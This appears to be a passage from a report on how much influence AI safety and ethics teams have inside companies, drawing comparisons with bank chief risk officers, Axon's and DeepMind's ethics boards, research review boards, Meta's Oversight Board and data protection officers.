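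Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of the 161 studies described companies giving responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. This figure counts how often researchers heard the complaint, not how many products suffered, and people who agree to discuss obstacles to their work will usually name some. But different research teams using different methods kept reporting the complaint from 2019 to 2025, so it is hard to dismiss as the grievance of a few unhappy employees.

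The same review found that companies had made real progress in organizing this work. In the early studies, individual enthusiasts often did it in whatever time they had. Since 2023, researchers have found more dedicated jobs, compulsory checks and internal audits, and some companies now include good documentation in employees' performance targets. Staff still report too little time and money, and resistance when their advice would delay a launch. These changes have evidently not removed the need for a sympathetic leader, although they may have made the work more likely to continue after one leaves.

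### How reorganisations remove a patron

A team can lose its patron even if nobody resigns. James, an intern at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that his team had three different bosses in three months. He couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried, so he risked repeating it. Ethics staff also spend a long time learning which engineers will listen and which manager can find money for a new dataset. A reorganisation moves those people elsewhere, even if the executive who orders it doesn't oppose ethics work.

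This means that a list of executive departures understates how often teams lose their backers. This could also explain the cuts at Microsoft and Meta without assuming that leaders were hostile. Both companies reorganised to ship generative AI faster, which broke the relationships the central teams had worked through.

Compulsory reviews should survive such changes better, because a product team has to complete them whether or not it knows anyone on the ethics staff. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with impact assessments at the start of a project and a committee that had to approve sensitive cases, and most of them liked this system. The researchers also asked ten acquaintances who were product managers at large technology companies whether their employer had a responsible AI team. Only one of the six who replied had heard of one. The sample is tiny,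 but executive support can't do much for a team that product managers don't know about.

### Personal risk and the case for a veto

Interviewees said they personally bore the risk of speaking up. Sam, a former employee of a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that being "very loud about putting more brakes on" was risky and meant appealing to leaders, because the normal process did not allow for it. Several people thought the risk was greater for staff from marginalised groups, and some cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Some practitioners whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed left their organisations within about a year, and a few described stress related to the work.

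The interviewees described risks as they perceived them, and the studies did not track dissenters to see how many lost their jobs, so the actual danger could be greater or smaller than these accounts suggest. Still, the fear itself affects a team's influence, because staff who expect punishment will raise fewer problems.

Rakova and colleagues also presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed how to improve an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to veto an AI system, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members. They thought it most important that nobody could overrule a veto.

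An ethics veto is the purest form of formal authority, and none of the ethics teams at Microsoft, Meta or Twitter is known to have had one. A company would also struggle to promise one credibly because, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argued, whoever grants a veto inside a company can usually withdraw it. Twitter's new owner could have abolished an ethics veto in the same week he cut most of the team. A veto held by investors or a board would be harder for executives to remove, unless they also controlled the shares.

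### Whether the findings apply to frontier safety teams

Deng and colleagues think it is unclear how far the research applies to companies that develop the most advanced models. Most of the studies they reviewed concerned older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict loan repayment. They call for studies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in particular. Five of the nine authors worked at Microsoft Research, so they knew one large company from the inside, but their employer also had an interest in how the field judges it.

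Ethics staff and frontier safety staff do different work, and the difference affects their influence. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2023) draws on 79 job advertisements and interviews with 14 practitioners to identify seven kinds of role, including researchers, data scientists, managers and policy analysts. Their tasks include testing models for fairness, assessing a product's social impact and launching ethics programmes. Frontier safety staff may do some of this, but they also test for dangerous capabilities and build safeguards that the company has promised to have in place before a launch, so a product manager can ignore an ethics adviser more easily than a missing safeguard.

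When the ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues recommended fairness tests, engineers would ask what score they had to reach. Often there was no agreed number, which frustrated many of the staff. Frontier teams have better answers because safety frameworks set thresholds, although some are vague and xAI's honesty limit is very loose. A team with a clear threshold has less persuading to do, and so needs less help from a patron, to establish that a model has failed.

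Findings about money and staff probably apply least to frontier developers. Deng and colleagues report that start-ups have more trouble supporting responsible AI than large companies do, because they are fighting to survive. Frontier developers are in as much of a hurry as start-ups but have far more money, and their leaders differ greatly in how they spend it. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff into safety work in late 2026, while xAI had reported a safety staff of four the year before.

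The findings on launch pressure, reorganisations and personal risk have closer parallels. David Robinson described OpenAI's staff as too rushed to consider major changes, and the company put its safety organisation under a research lead twice in under two years. Whether or not its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 was fair, their colleagues had reason to wonder which conversations with outsiders were safe. Frontier safety researchers can probably find another job more easily than most ethics staff, since rival labs compete to hire them. That reduces the personal risk of speaking up but doesn't help the team they leave behind.

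For one study in the review, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, so she could see how their views changed. If someone did this at a frontier developer and a patron happened to leave between the two rounds, staff could describe their influence before and after the departure without relying on memory. Non-disclosure agreements would be the main obstacle, as they were for Ali and colleagues.

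## Chief risk officers in banks

AI companies have too few safety teams for a statistical study, but banks have long employed people to limit the risks their more profitable colleagues take. A chief risk officer leads this work, and US law has required large banks to have one since 2015. Researchers can therefore check whether a legal requirement gives such staff influence even when the chief executive doesn't back them.

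### The three lines

Banks usually divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called the three lines. The first line is the business units, such as lending teams and trading desks, which take risks to make money and must manage them day to day. The second line is the risk staff, who measure how much risk the business units are taking, set or recommend limits, and challenge decisions that look dangerous. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs.

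The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 because it had not separated trading from record-keeping. Nick Leeson ran both its futures trading in Singapore and the office that recorded the trades, so he could hide losses that eventually reached £827 million.

A chief risk officer heads the second line. The officer's powers vary by bank but typically include refusing a very large loan, a risky new product or a trader's request to exceed a limit. The business unit can often appeal a refusal to a committee or the chief executive. The board decides how much risk the bank may take overall, and it can raise that amount if the chief executive persuades it to.

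The finance company GE Capital is usually credited with creating the first chief risk officer post, for James Lam in 1993. Until then, most financial companies had one group watching for bad loans and another watching the trading desks, and nobody measured the combined risk. Banks had a further reason to create the post when regulators began letting large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed.

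### Whether banks with stronger risk staff were safer

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Together these held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, the researchers combined six facts about a company into an index of how strong its risk management was:

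- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether the officer ranked as an executive
- whether the officer was among its five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average.

Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, a company that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 5.4% to 13.2% less tail risk the following year, depending on the statistical method. For a typical company, that would mean an average bad-day loss of 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. For the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, the estimated reduction was about 11%.

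That benefit is modest, and the risk officer may not be its main cause. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with better oversight. Over the longer period, neither was statistically significantly associated with tail risk once the researchers compared each company with itself over time.

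Their data also show that having a chief risk officer was not much protection by itself. By their definition, 40% of the companies had one in 1994 and all of them did by 2008, the worst year of the crisis. The definition was broad, since it could include a chief lending or compliance officer with company-wide responsibility.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared 85 US banks by whom the chief risk officer reported to. Shareholders in these banks lost an average of 26% between July 2007 and December 2008. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, they estimated that shareholders did about 24 percentage points better where the officer reported to the board, and about 28 points worse where the officer reported to the chief executive. Having the officer on the executive board made no significant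 difference.

These effects are very large, but only seven of the banks had a risk officer who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have produced much of either result. Shareholders' returns are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a reckless bank can be lucky for 18 months.

Aebi and colleagues' results for board risk committees suggest that oversight structures may not help if they exist mainly on paper. In one version of their analysis, having a committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in a year added almost five points. By that estimate, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year to be better than none, while the average committee met about four times.

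### Whether careful banks choose strong risk officers

A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer, who then gets credit for the bank's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following years and did not strengthen it faster than other banks, so their attitude to risk seems to have persisted after the crisis.

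The researchers tried to separate the effect of strong risk staff from the effect of the bank's attitude to risk. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any part of its culture that never changes. To account for banks whose attitude did change, they predicted the strength of each bank's risk management from what other banks of similar size had done after 1998. Stronger risk management still went with lower tail risk. But banks of similar size also face similar competitors and regulators, so this method may not have removed every other influence. A careful new chief executive, acting as the risk officer's patron, could produce much the same results by promoting the risk officer and cutting back on dangerous lending in the same year.

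The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the crisis, made a better test possible. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already complied, while others had to create the committee or the post whether their leaders wanted it or not. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared how risk changed in the two groups. It also compared banks on either side of the size thresholds.

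The researchers later extended their data to 2018 and summarised the results in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Across 120 versions of the analysis, the new committees and officers were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% and significantly higher risk in 14%, and the rest showed no clear effect. There is less evidence on officers than on committees, because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold to make a comparison around it.

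Both sets of results can be right, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured the risk staff's standing, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether the bank had created the required post and committee. A bank that appoints a risk officer only to satisfy the law can choose someone timid or leave that person out of important meetings. Balasubramanyan and colleagues' Dodd-Frank study comes closest to showing what formal structure achieves without a patron, and on average the structure made no measurable difference to risk.

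Risk officers may also want something different from what regulators expect. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin examined the largest US banks from 1995 to 2010 and concluded that appointing a chief risk officer encouraged banks to hold more of the new, complex derivatives. The officers aimed to earn the highest return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives helped them do so. Pernell said in an American Sociological Association press release that officers came to see the bank's margin for error as a waste of shareholders' money. Other managers may have become less careful once somebody else was in charge of risk.

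Banks can use derivatives to reduce risk as well as to add it, so larger holdings don't prove that a bank had become riskier. But the study calls into question the usual assumption that the head of a second line will be more cautious than the people who run the business. An AI company could have the same problem if it judged its head of safety mainly by how smoothly launches went.

### Three officers who lost the argument

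Madelyn Antoncic, chief risk officer at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, objected to the amount of risk the bank was taking as it bought more and more commercial property and lent heavily to fund takeovers. Lehman's executives raised its overall risk limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion for 2007 and exceeded several narrower limits. In September of that year, they moved Antoncic to a job in government relations and gave her post to Christopher O'Meara, the chief financial officer. Lehman went bankrupt a year later.

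Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner, found that Lehman's executives had repeatedly overridden its risk controls. He concluded that most of those decisions, however poor, were within the discretion the law gives executives. Lehman had set the limits itself, so its leaders could set them aside without breaking any outside rule. Antoncic had already lost the decisive arguments before she was removed as chief risk officer.

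In 2004, James Crosby, the chief executive of the British bank HBOS, dismissed Paul Moore, its head of group regulatory risk. Moore told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board about a reckless sales culture. According to Moore, the new group risk director came from sales and had never worked in risk management. The accounting firm KPMG investigated Moore's complaint for HBOS and did not uphold it. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, and Moore disputed its independence.

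HBOS needed a rescue in 2008. Its heaviest losses came from lending to companies and from its foreign business, while Moore had worried most about sales to ordinary customers. His case is therefore better evidence of how HBOS treated its risk staff than of whether he foresaw its collapse.

Michael Roseman, a former chief risk officer of the brokerage MF Global, told a congressional subcommittee in 2012 that he had warned the board about a growing bet on the bonds of indebted European governments. Jon Corzine, the chief executive, was behind the bet, and the directors approved higher limits for it. Roseman left in early 2011. The position had reached about $6.3 billion when MF Global went bankrupt that October. Access to the board gives a risk officer little influence if the directors trust the chief executive's judgement more.

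All three firms filled the job again, so a count of posts would have shown no change, but the new officers knew what had happened to their predecessors. These cases became famous because the firms failed, whereas a risk officer who wrongly blocks a profitable deal does not prompt a public inquiry. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how often executives overrule their risk officers, or how often the officers are right.

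### Eight months without a risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had no chief risk officer for most of 2022. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April and left in October, and Kim Olson took over in December, according to investingLive's *SVB did not have a chief risk officer from April to December* (2023). Interest rates were rising fast in those months, which cut the value of the long-term bonds the bank had bought with its customers' deposits. Customers rushed to withdraw their money the following March, and regulators closed the bank.

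The Federal Reserve (2023) reached four conclusions about the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, the first being that the bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks. It also faulted its own supervisors, who did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew and did too little about the weaknesses they found. The last conclusion was that a shift in supervisory policy had lowered standards and hindered effective supervision. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, found this the most interesting part of the review but also the vaguest. VOA highlighted the review's finding that the bank had no pay incentives tied to risk management.

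The vacancy probably made matters worse, but it was not the main cause. According to the full review, the bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, when Izurieta was in the job. In April 2022, the month she stopped doing the job, the bank changed an assumption in its model, which made the risk look smaller. A strong successor might have challenged that change or insisted on better protection against rising rates, but by then the bank had bought most of the bonds.

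US rules required a bank of Silicon Valley Bank's size to have a chief risk officer, but the post still became vacant. Such a rule depends on supervisors who notice a vacancy and press the bank to fill it. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growing risks.

### What the rules take out of a chief executive's hands

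The main US rule, 12 CFR 252.33 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), covers bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. The board must have an independent committee that deals only with risk and reports directly to the full board. The chief risk officer answers to both this committee and the chief executive. The officer must report to the committee at least once a quarter and tell it about emerging risks and any weaknesses in how the company manages them. The company must also pay the officer in a way that encourages an objective view of risk, so a bonus that depended mainly on trading profits would be hard to defend. The Code of Federal Regulations sets the same terms for officers at companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

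Reporting to both the chief executive and the board's committee matters most when the two disagree. The chief executive can no longer decide alone what the board hears about risk, but can still make the officer's working life difficult. The rule doesn't give the committee sole power to dismiss the officer.

Other rules fill that gap. A different regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises large national banks. Under the standards for these banks in the Code of Federal Regulations, as they stood in 2023, the board or its risk committee had to approve the appointment, pay and removal of the head of risk, and no executive in charge of a business unit could oversee the risk staff. In Switzerland, the regulator FINMA (2017) makes a bank's governing body responsible for appointing and removing the chief risk officer.

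Britain also holds senior managers personally accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in 2016, regulators must approve anyone before they become chief executive or chief risk officer. The bank must write down what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. A bank also needs its board's approval to remove the head of risk.

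Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, a bank's chief executive can still overrule the risk officer, but would find it harder to claim afterwards that the risk was somebody else's job. Pleasing the chief executive is also no longer the safest choice for the risk officer's career, because an officer who allows a disastrous decision may never get regulators' approval for another senior post.

In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a senior employee. Staley kept his job, and the fine was small for a bank chief executive. But he had to pay it himself, and other chief executives learned that they could be personally fined for trying to identify a whistleblower.

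The table combines the American, British and Swiss rules. The closest equivalent in a bank to a say over model release is a say over which risks to take.

| Channel | What the rules take from the chief executive | What the chief executive keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Freedom to tie the risk officer's pay mainly to profits | Much of the control over the risk staff's budget |
| Reporting line | Being the officer's only boss | Being one of two bosses |
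| Say over risk | Freedom to ignore limits the board has approved | Power to overrule the officer within those limits and to ask the board for higher ones |
| Access to information | Control over what the board hears about risk | The chance to give the board a rival account |
| Protection from dismissal | The sole right to remove the officer, under some of the rules | The chance to persuade the board to do it |

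### Why the same powers produce different influence

Risk officers with similar powers on paper can differ greatly in what they achieve. For *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Anette Mikes studied risk officers at several banks. Some aimed to be strategic advisers, who influenced important business decisions as experts, and others aimed to be strategic controllers, who built risk into how the bank measured performance. Mikes connected these roles with different attitudes to risk models. "Quantitative enthusiasts" were happy to let the models guide decisions, while "quantitative skeptics" treated them as one aid to judgement.

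A risk officer who acts as a controller would probably have more lasting influence than one who acts as an adviser. An adviser's influence depends on who is willing to listen, so a successor may have to earn it again. A controller's risk measures can stay in the bonus formula after both the officer and the chief executive have left, but if the measures miss an important danger, that mistake stays too.

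Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. Personal connections with decision-makers helped the risk managers gain influence, and so did toolmaking, the researchers' term for creating reports and models that executives found useful and adapting them as needs changed. Risk staff who did this well could compete with the bank's other groups of experts for executives' attention. Two banks are too few to show how common this is, but the study describes a way for staff to gain influence without a new patron or a new rule. OpenAI's Preparedness team did something similar by developing a framework that became a regular part of launches.

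Risk officers find it hard to work around a hostile or indifferent chief executive. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* reported that they could do little to control risk without the chief executive's explicit support. When JPMorgan Chase's risk officer retired, the chief executive, James Dimon, took on the role until the bank found a replacement. The article said he was by most accounts doing fine, but while he held both jobs, the risk function had no independent head to challenge him.

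JPMorgan later had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, and still lost $6 billion in 2012 on a flawed trading strategy in London, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). The loss shows that a well-regarded bank with all the recommended posts could miss a very large risk. It doesn't prove that the officer was powerless, because no system of oversight prevents every loss.

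### What AI companies could copy

AI companies could adopt some of the banks' rules now, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already borrows from the risk-officer model. The easiest rules to copy are those on who oversees the head of risk and who can dismiss that person, though they would change some current arrangements. Mia Glaese's joint responsibility for research and safety at OpenAI would be hard to reconcile with the American standards for large national banks, and so might Anthropic's choice of technical leaders as its first two Responsible Scaling Officers.

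Other parts of the system need an outside authority. Bank supervisors can demand documents, interview staff and restrict a bank's business. The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's size from 2018 to 2025 because of its poor governance and risk management. A penalty like that gives a bank's risk staff a strong argument for more money, whoever the chief executive is. Risk staff also talk to government examiners as a normal part of their jobs. At OpenAI, by contrast, Tomek Korbak says he lost his job over how he communicated with METR.

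Capital rules also help a bank's risk staff by requiring the bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, usually more for riskier loans. If the risk staff decide that a loan is riskier than it looked, it can become less profitable even if no executive agrees with them. An AI company's safety framework can also make a dangerous model more expensive by requiring extra safeguards. But unlike a bank, which can't change its capital rules, the company can rewrite its framework.

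Banks' data is the hardest thing for AI companies to copy. Banks have records of millions of loans that borrowers did or didn't repay, and their models still failed badly in 2008, when house prices fell across the United States at once. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems helping to cause catastrophes. This also limits how directly AI companies can follow David Robinson's advice to learn from safety-critical industries. A head of AI safety would struggle to become a strategic controller in Mikes's sense, because there is no trusted number to put in the bonus formula. They would have to rely more on expert judgement, which an impatient chief executive can dismiss more easily than a breached limit. An AI company's head of safety may therefore need stronger protection than a bank's risk officer.

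Requiring board approval for the dismissal would provide some of that protection at a company with an independent board. It would provide much less at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors. British banks must also notify regulators when a senior manager leaves, so an outsider with legal powers can ask why.

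## Corporate ethics boards and research review boards

A chief risk officer is still an employee, even where the law limits who can dismiss one. Companies have also sought ethical advice from outsiders who don't depend on them for a living. Most outside boards can only advise, and the company that creates one can ignore it or close it. A few bodies have more power, because a company or university must accept their refusal or at least may not punish the person who objects. Safety teams at AI companies mostly resemble the advisory boards, so what happened to outside advisers once executives stopped listening is relevant to them.

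### Google's nine-day council

MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) reports that Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, announced an outside council on AI on 26 March 2019. Its eight members included a philosopher, a behavioural economist, a former US diplomat and Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary afterwards, according to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). The announcement gave the council no power to make decisions.

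Within a week, one member had declined the invitation and Google employees were petitioning against another, James, as Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reported. The employees objected to her views on transgender rights and immigration. On 4 April Google closed the council, which had never met, by adding a note to the top of its announcement.

Walker, the council's patron, kept his job, so the loss of a patron doesn't explain why the council closed. Google wanted the council partly to avoid controversy, and executives had little reason to defend it once it became controversial. The council had no product decisions to consider, so the member's withdrawal can't have changed any.

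### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

DeepMind set up its panel of independent reviewers in 2016, together with its health unit. The unit was building Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients at risk of kidney injury. Suleyman and King (2017) explained in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the company wanted reviewers "who could be angry and critical". Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, was the panel's most visible patron.

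The nine reviewers had unusual freedom. They signed no non-disclosure agreements and could commission outside experts at DeepMind's expense, according to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018). Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. They had the app's security tested, and DeepMind worked on the minor flaws the testers found. They asked the company to publish its future contracts with public bodies, and it published two new ones.

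DeepMind's review panel could not order the company to do anything. In 2017 the panel commissioned a legal opinion on DeepMind's handling of patient records from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. The opinion matched the view of Britain's data protection regulator on DeepMind's legal role, but only the regulator could rule that the trust had broken the law and make it promise changes. DeepMind also kept some control over the panel, because under terms agreed by 2018 the company's head of applied AI had the final say on new reviewers.

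In November 2018 DeepMind announced that its health unit was moving to Google, and Research Professional News reported that this would end the panel. A DeepMind spokesperson, quoted in a report carried by MacSurfer, said the panel belonged to a British business and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global one. That may have been sincere, but Google could have enlarged the panel instead, and no known agreement required it to keep one.

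The reviewers had been pressing DeepMind to explain its relationship with Google more clearly, and the panel closed because that relationship changed. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reports that some members had questioned how much information they received and how much influence their recommendations had. The panel's own 2018 report had described its access as broad, so either the access got worse or the members disagreed about it. The members are not known to have resigned together, so it is unclear whether such a protest would have changed Google's mind.

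### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers and is the leading supplier of body cameras to American police. Its AI ethics board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. One was Miles Brundage, who later led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. The board could only advise, but Axon had promised to consult it.

For about four years, Axon often took its AI ethics board's advice. It kept facial recognition off its cameras, withdrew a tool for collecting social media data and supported laws on licence plate readers, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The board therefore had considerable real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, over decisions that formally belonged to the company.

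Axon then asked the board about a Taser-armed drone that police might use where an officer would otherwise fire a gun. The board deliberated for more than a year, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. Members saw that such a drone could save lives, but most doubted that all of the roughly 18,000 American police agencies would use it responsibly. They also feared that officers would use force more readily from a distance. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the meeting, said the drone had been one of the dreams of Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith.

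A few weeks later, gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo and 21 at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced a much larger plan to install Taser drones, guided by cameras and AI surveillance, in schools and other public places. The board had never considered this plan. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Friedman had "begged" Smith to consult the members first.

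Nine members resigned on 6 June. They included Mecole Jordan-McBride, who had voted for the small pilot, so the protest went beyond the original disagreement. Smith announced the same day that Axon was pausing the project, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The resignations brought about a pause that the board's vote had not, but the members could resign only once.

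Axon soon returned to the idea:

- In January 2023 Smith demonstrated new drone technology at a company conference. Axon called Taser drones in schools an idea that was still a long way off.
- In July 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. That September it told The Markup that the Taser drone was still in its research pipeline, with nothing for sale.
- In late 2025 it lobbied Congress on a House bill to set up a trial of "de-escalation" drones, according to a disclosure by Axon (2026).
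- In April 2026 Senator Jim Justice introduced a Senate version. It would give police SWAT teams a quicker way to get permission to fly drones with non-lethal weapons "such as a taser", according to the Office of Senator Jim Justice (2026).
- In November 2026 Axon agreed to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, a $1.2 billion deal described by Roebuck (2026), in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*.

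The resignations appear to have delayed the armed drone without ending Axon's interest in it, although the Skydio deal has no known connection with Tasers. The House bill may cover a narrower range of devices than the Senate one. Whether American police may use armed drones now depends mainly on legislators and aviation officials. Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, warned that they had little time left to restrict such weapons.

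The board's best-known success has also been partly reversed. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with watch lists of about 7,000 people, the Associated Press reported. Smith said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. The board had objected partly because it was unreliable, so improvements could justify a different answer. But Friedman wanted Axon to publish its test results, and Axon no longer had an independent board with its old members to ask for them privately.

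In September 2022 Axon created a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by one of its own executive vice-presidents. A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a council that advises the company's directors and helps with training and product reviews. The council may do useful work, but there is no public sign that it has opposed anything Smith strongly wanted.

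Like Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, Axon's ethics board lost its influence without losing its patron, since Smith ran the company throughout. He had accepted the board's advice on products he could do without, but did not follow it when it conflicted with a project he cared about.

### Review boards that can refuse a study

American universities and hospitals usually appoint their own institutional review boards, the committees that examine proposed research on people. A federal rule, 45 CFR 46.112, makes these boards less dependent than Axon's. An institution's officials may stop a study that a review board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused.

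The Common Rule covers human-subjects research that most federal agencies conduct or fund, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. A review board needs at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. It can demand changes to a study and suspend one already under way. Once the board has refused a study, a powerful friend in the dean's office can do little for the researcher, except perhaps help improve the proposal.

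The government can punish institutions that neglect these duties. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma experiment at Johns Hopkins University. Federal officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. With so much money at risk, even an unsympathetic university president has a reason to take the board seriously.

These rules do not normally cover an AI company's decision to release a model. OpenAI's safety committee has a comparable power to halt a launch under commitments to two state attorneys general, but no general law requires its rivals to have such a committee.

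### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, decides whether individual posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funded it through an irrevocable trust, initially with $130 million, so executives can't withdraw that money after an unwelcome ruling. Under the charter, members can't lose their seats over how they decide a case. Meta must carry out a decision on a post unless doing so could break the law, but it only has to consider and respond to policy recommendations.

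In June 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta followed the order but declined the recommendation. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure.

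No statute forces Meta to obey the board, so its authority still rests partly on the kind of promise Baker, Gibbons and Murphy describe. The trust and the public rulings make the promise harder to break. It is also fairly easy for Meta to keep, because removing or restoring one post seldom affects its business much. A binding power to delay a new AI model would test a company's commitment far more.

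### The data protection officer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects data protection officers, who advise their employers but can't forbid a use of data. Public authorities must appoint one, and so must companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. Under Article 38, the officer reports directly to the highest level of management and takes no instructions on how to do the job. The employer must provide the necessary resources and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. The officer must also cooperate with the regulator.

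In 2018 the German engineering company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, saying it was reorganising and would outsource the work. The GDPR's ban covers only dismissals connected with the officer's tasks, but German law required a serious reason for any dismissal. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany could keep this stricter protection, provided it didn't prevent companies from removing officers who were unfit for the job.

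That limit matters because reorganisations have ended many AI safety and ethics teams. A rule against punishing safety staff for their work would still let a company abolish their jobs for business reasons, and the staff would have to show that the stated reason was false. German officers are better protected because their employer always needs a serious reason to dismiss them.

### Whether binding boards judge well

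A board that nobody can overrule may still be slow, inconsistent or wrong. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes an effort to get the same low-risk study approved at 43 clinics for American veterans. One site exempted it from review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

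Boards can also be too lenient. The Johns Hopkins board had approved the experiment in which Roche died, and federal investigators found that it had not discussed most proposals individually at its meetings. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) revealed that it had submitted a fake trial of a made-up surgical gel, from a company that didn't exist, to three commercial review boards. Two rejected the trial, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it.

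Commercial boards earn fees from the people whose research they review, so a strict one risks losing customers. Even a board with a legal veto can therefore depend on the people it oversees for its income, much as a safety team depends on an executive for its budget. We can't tell from one sting how often this dependence affects decisions, and two of the three boards did their job.

These failures are a stronger argument for designing binding boards carefully than for returning to purely advisory ones. Axon's advisory board spent more than a year considering the drone, and the company's chief executive announced a bolder version within weeks. Outside rules can also correct some of the faults. Since 2020, federal rules have required most studies at several American sites to use a single review board, which should prevent much of the duplication that Green and colleagues encountered, although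 that board's mistakes now affect every site.

Slow reviews would be a serious problem for AI companies. A 19-month review would span several generations of models, and executives would press for exemptions. A board could work faster if it reviewed only models above a stated danger threshold and had its own technical staff.

### The bodies on the five channels

Where a safety team might have a say over a release, these boards might have a say over a product, a study, a post or a use of data.

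| Body | Resources | Reporting line | Say over the decision | Access to information | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | None on record | Advice to Google | None | Never met | None; closed in nine days |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | DeepMind paid for outside analysis | Published a yearly report | None | Broad, though some members questioned it | None on record |
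| Axon's board | Unclear | Advice to Axon | None beyond a promise of consultation | Saw products in development | None on record |
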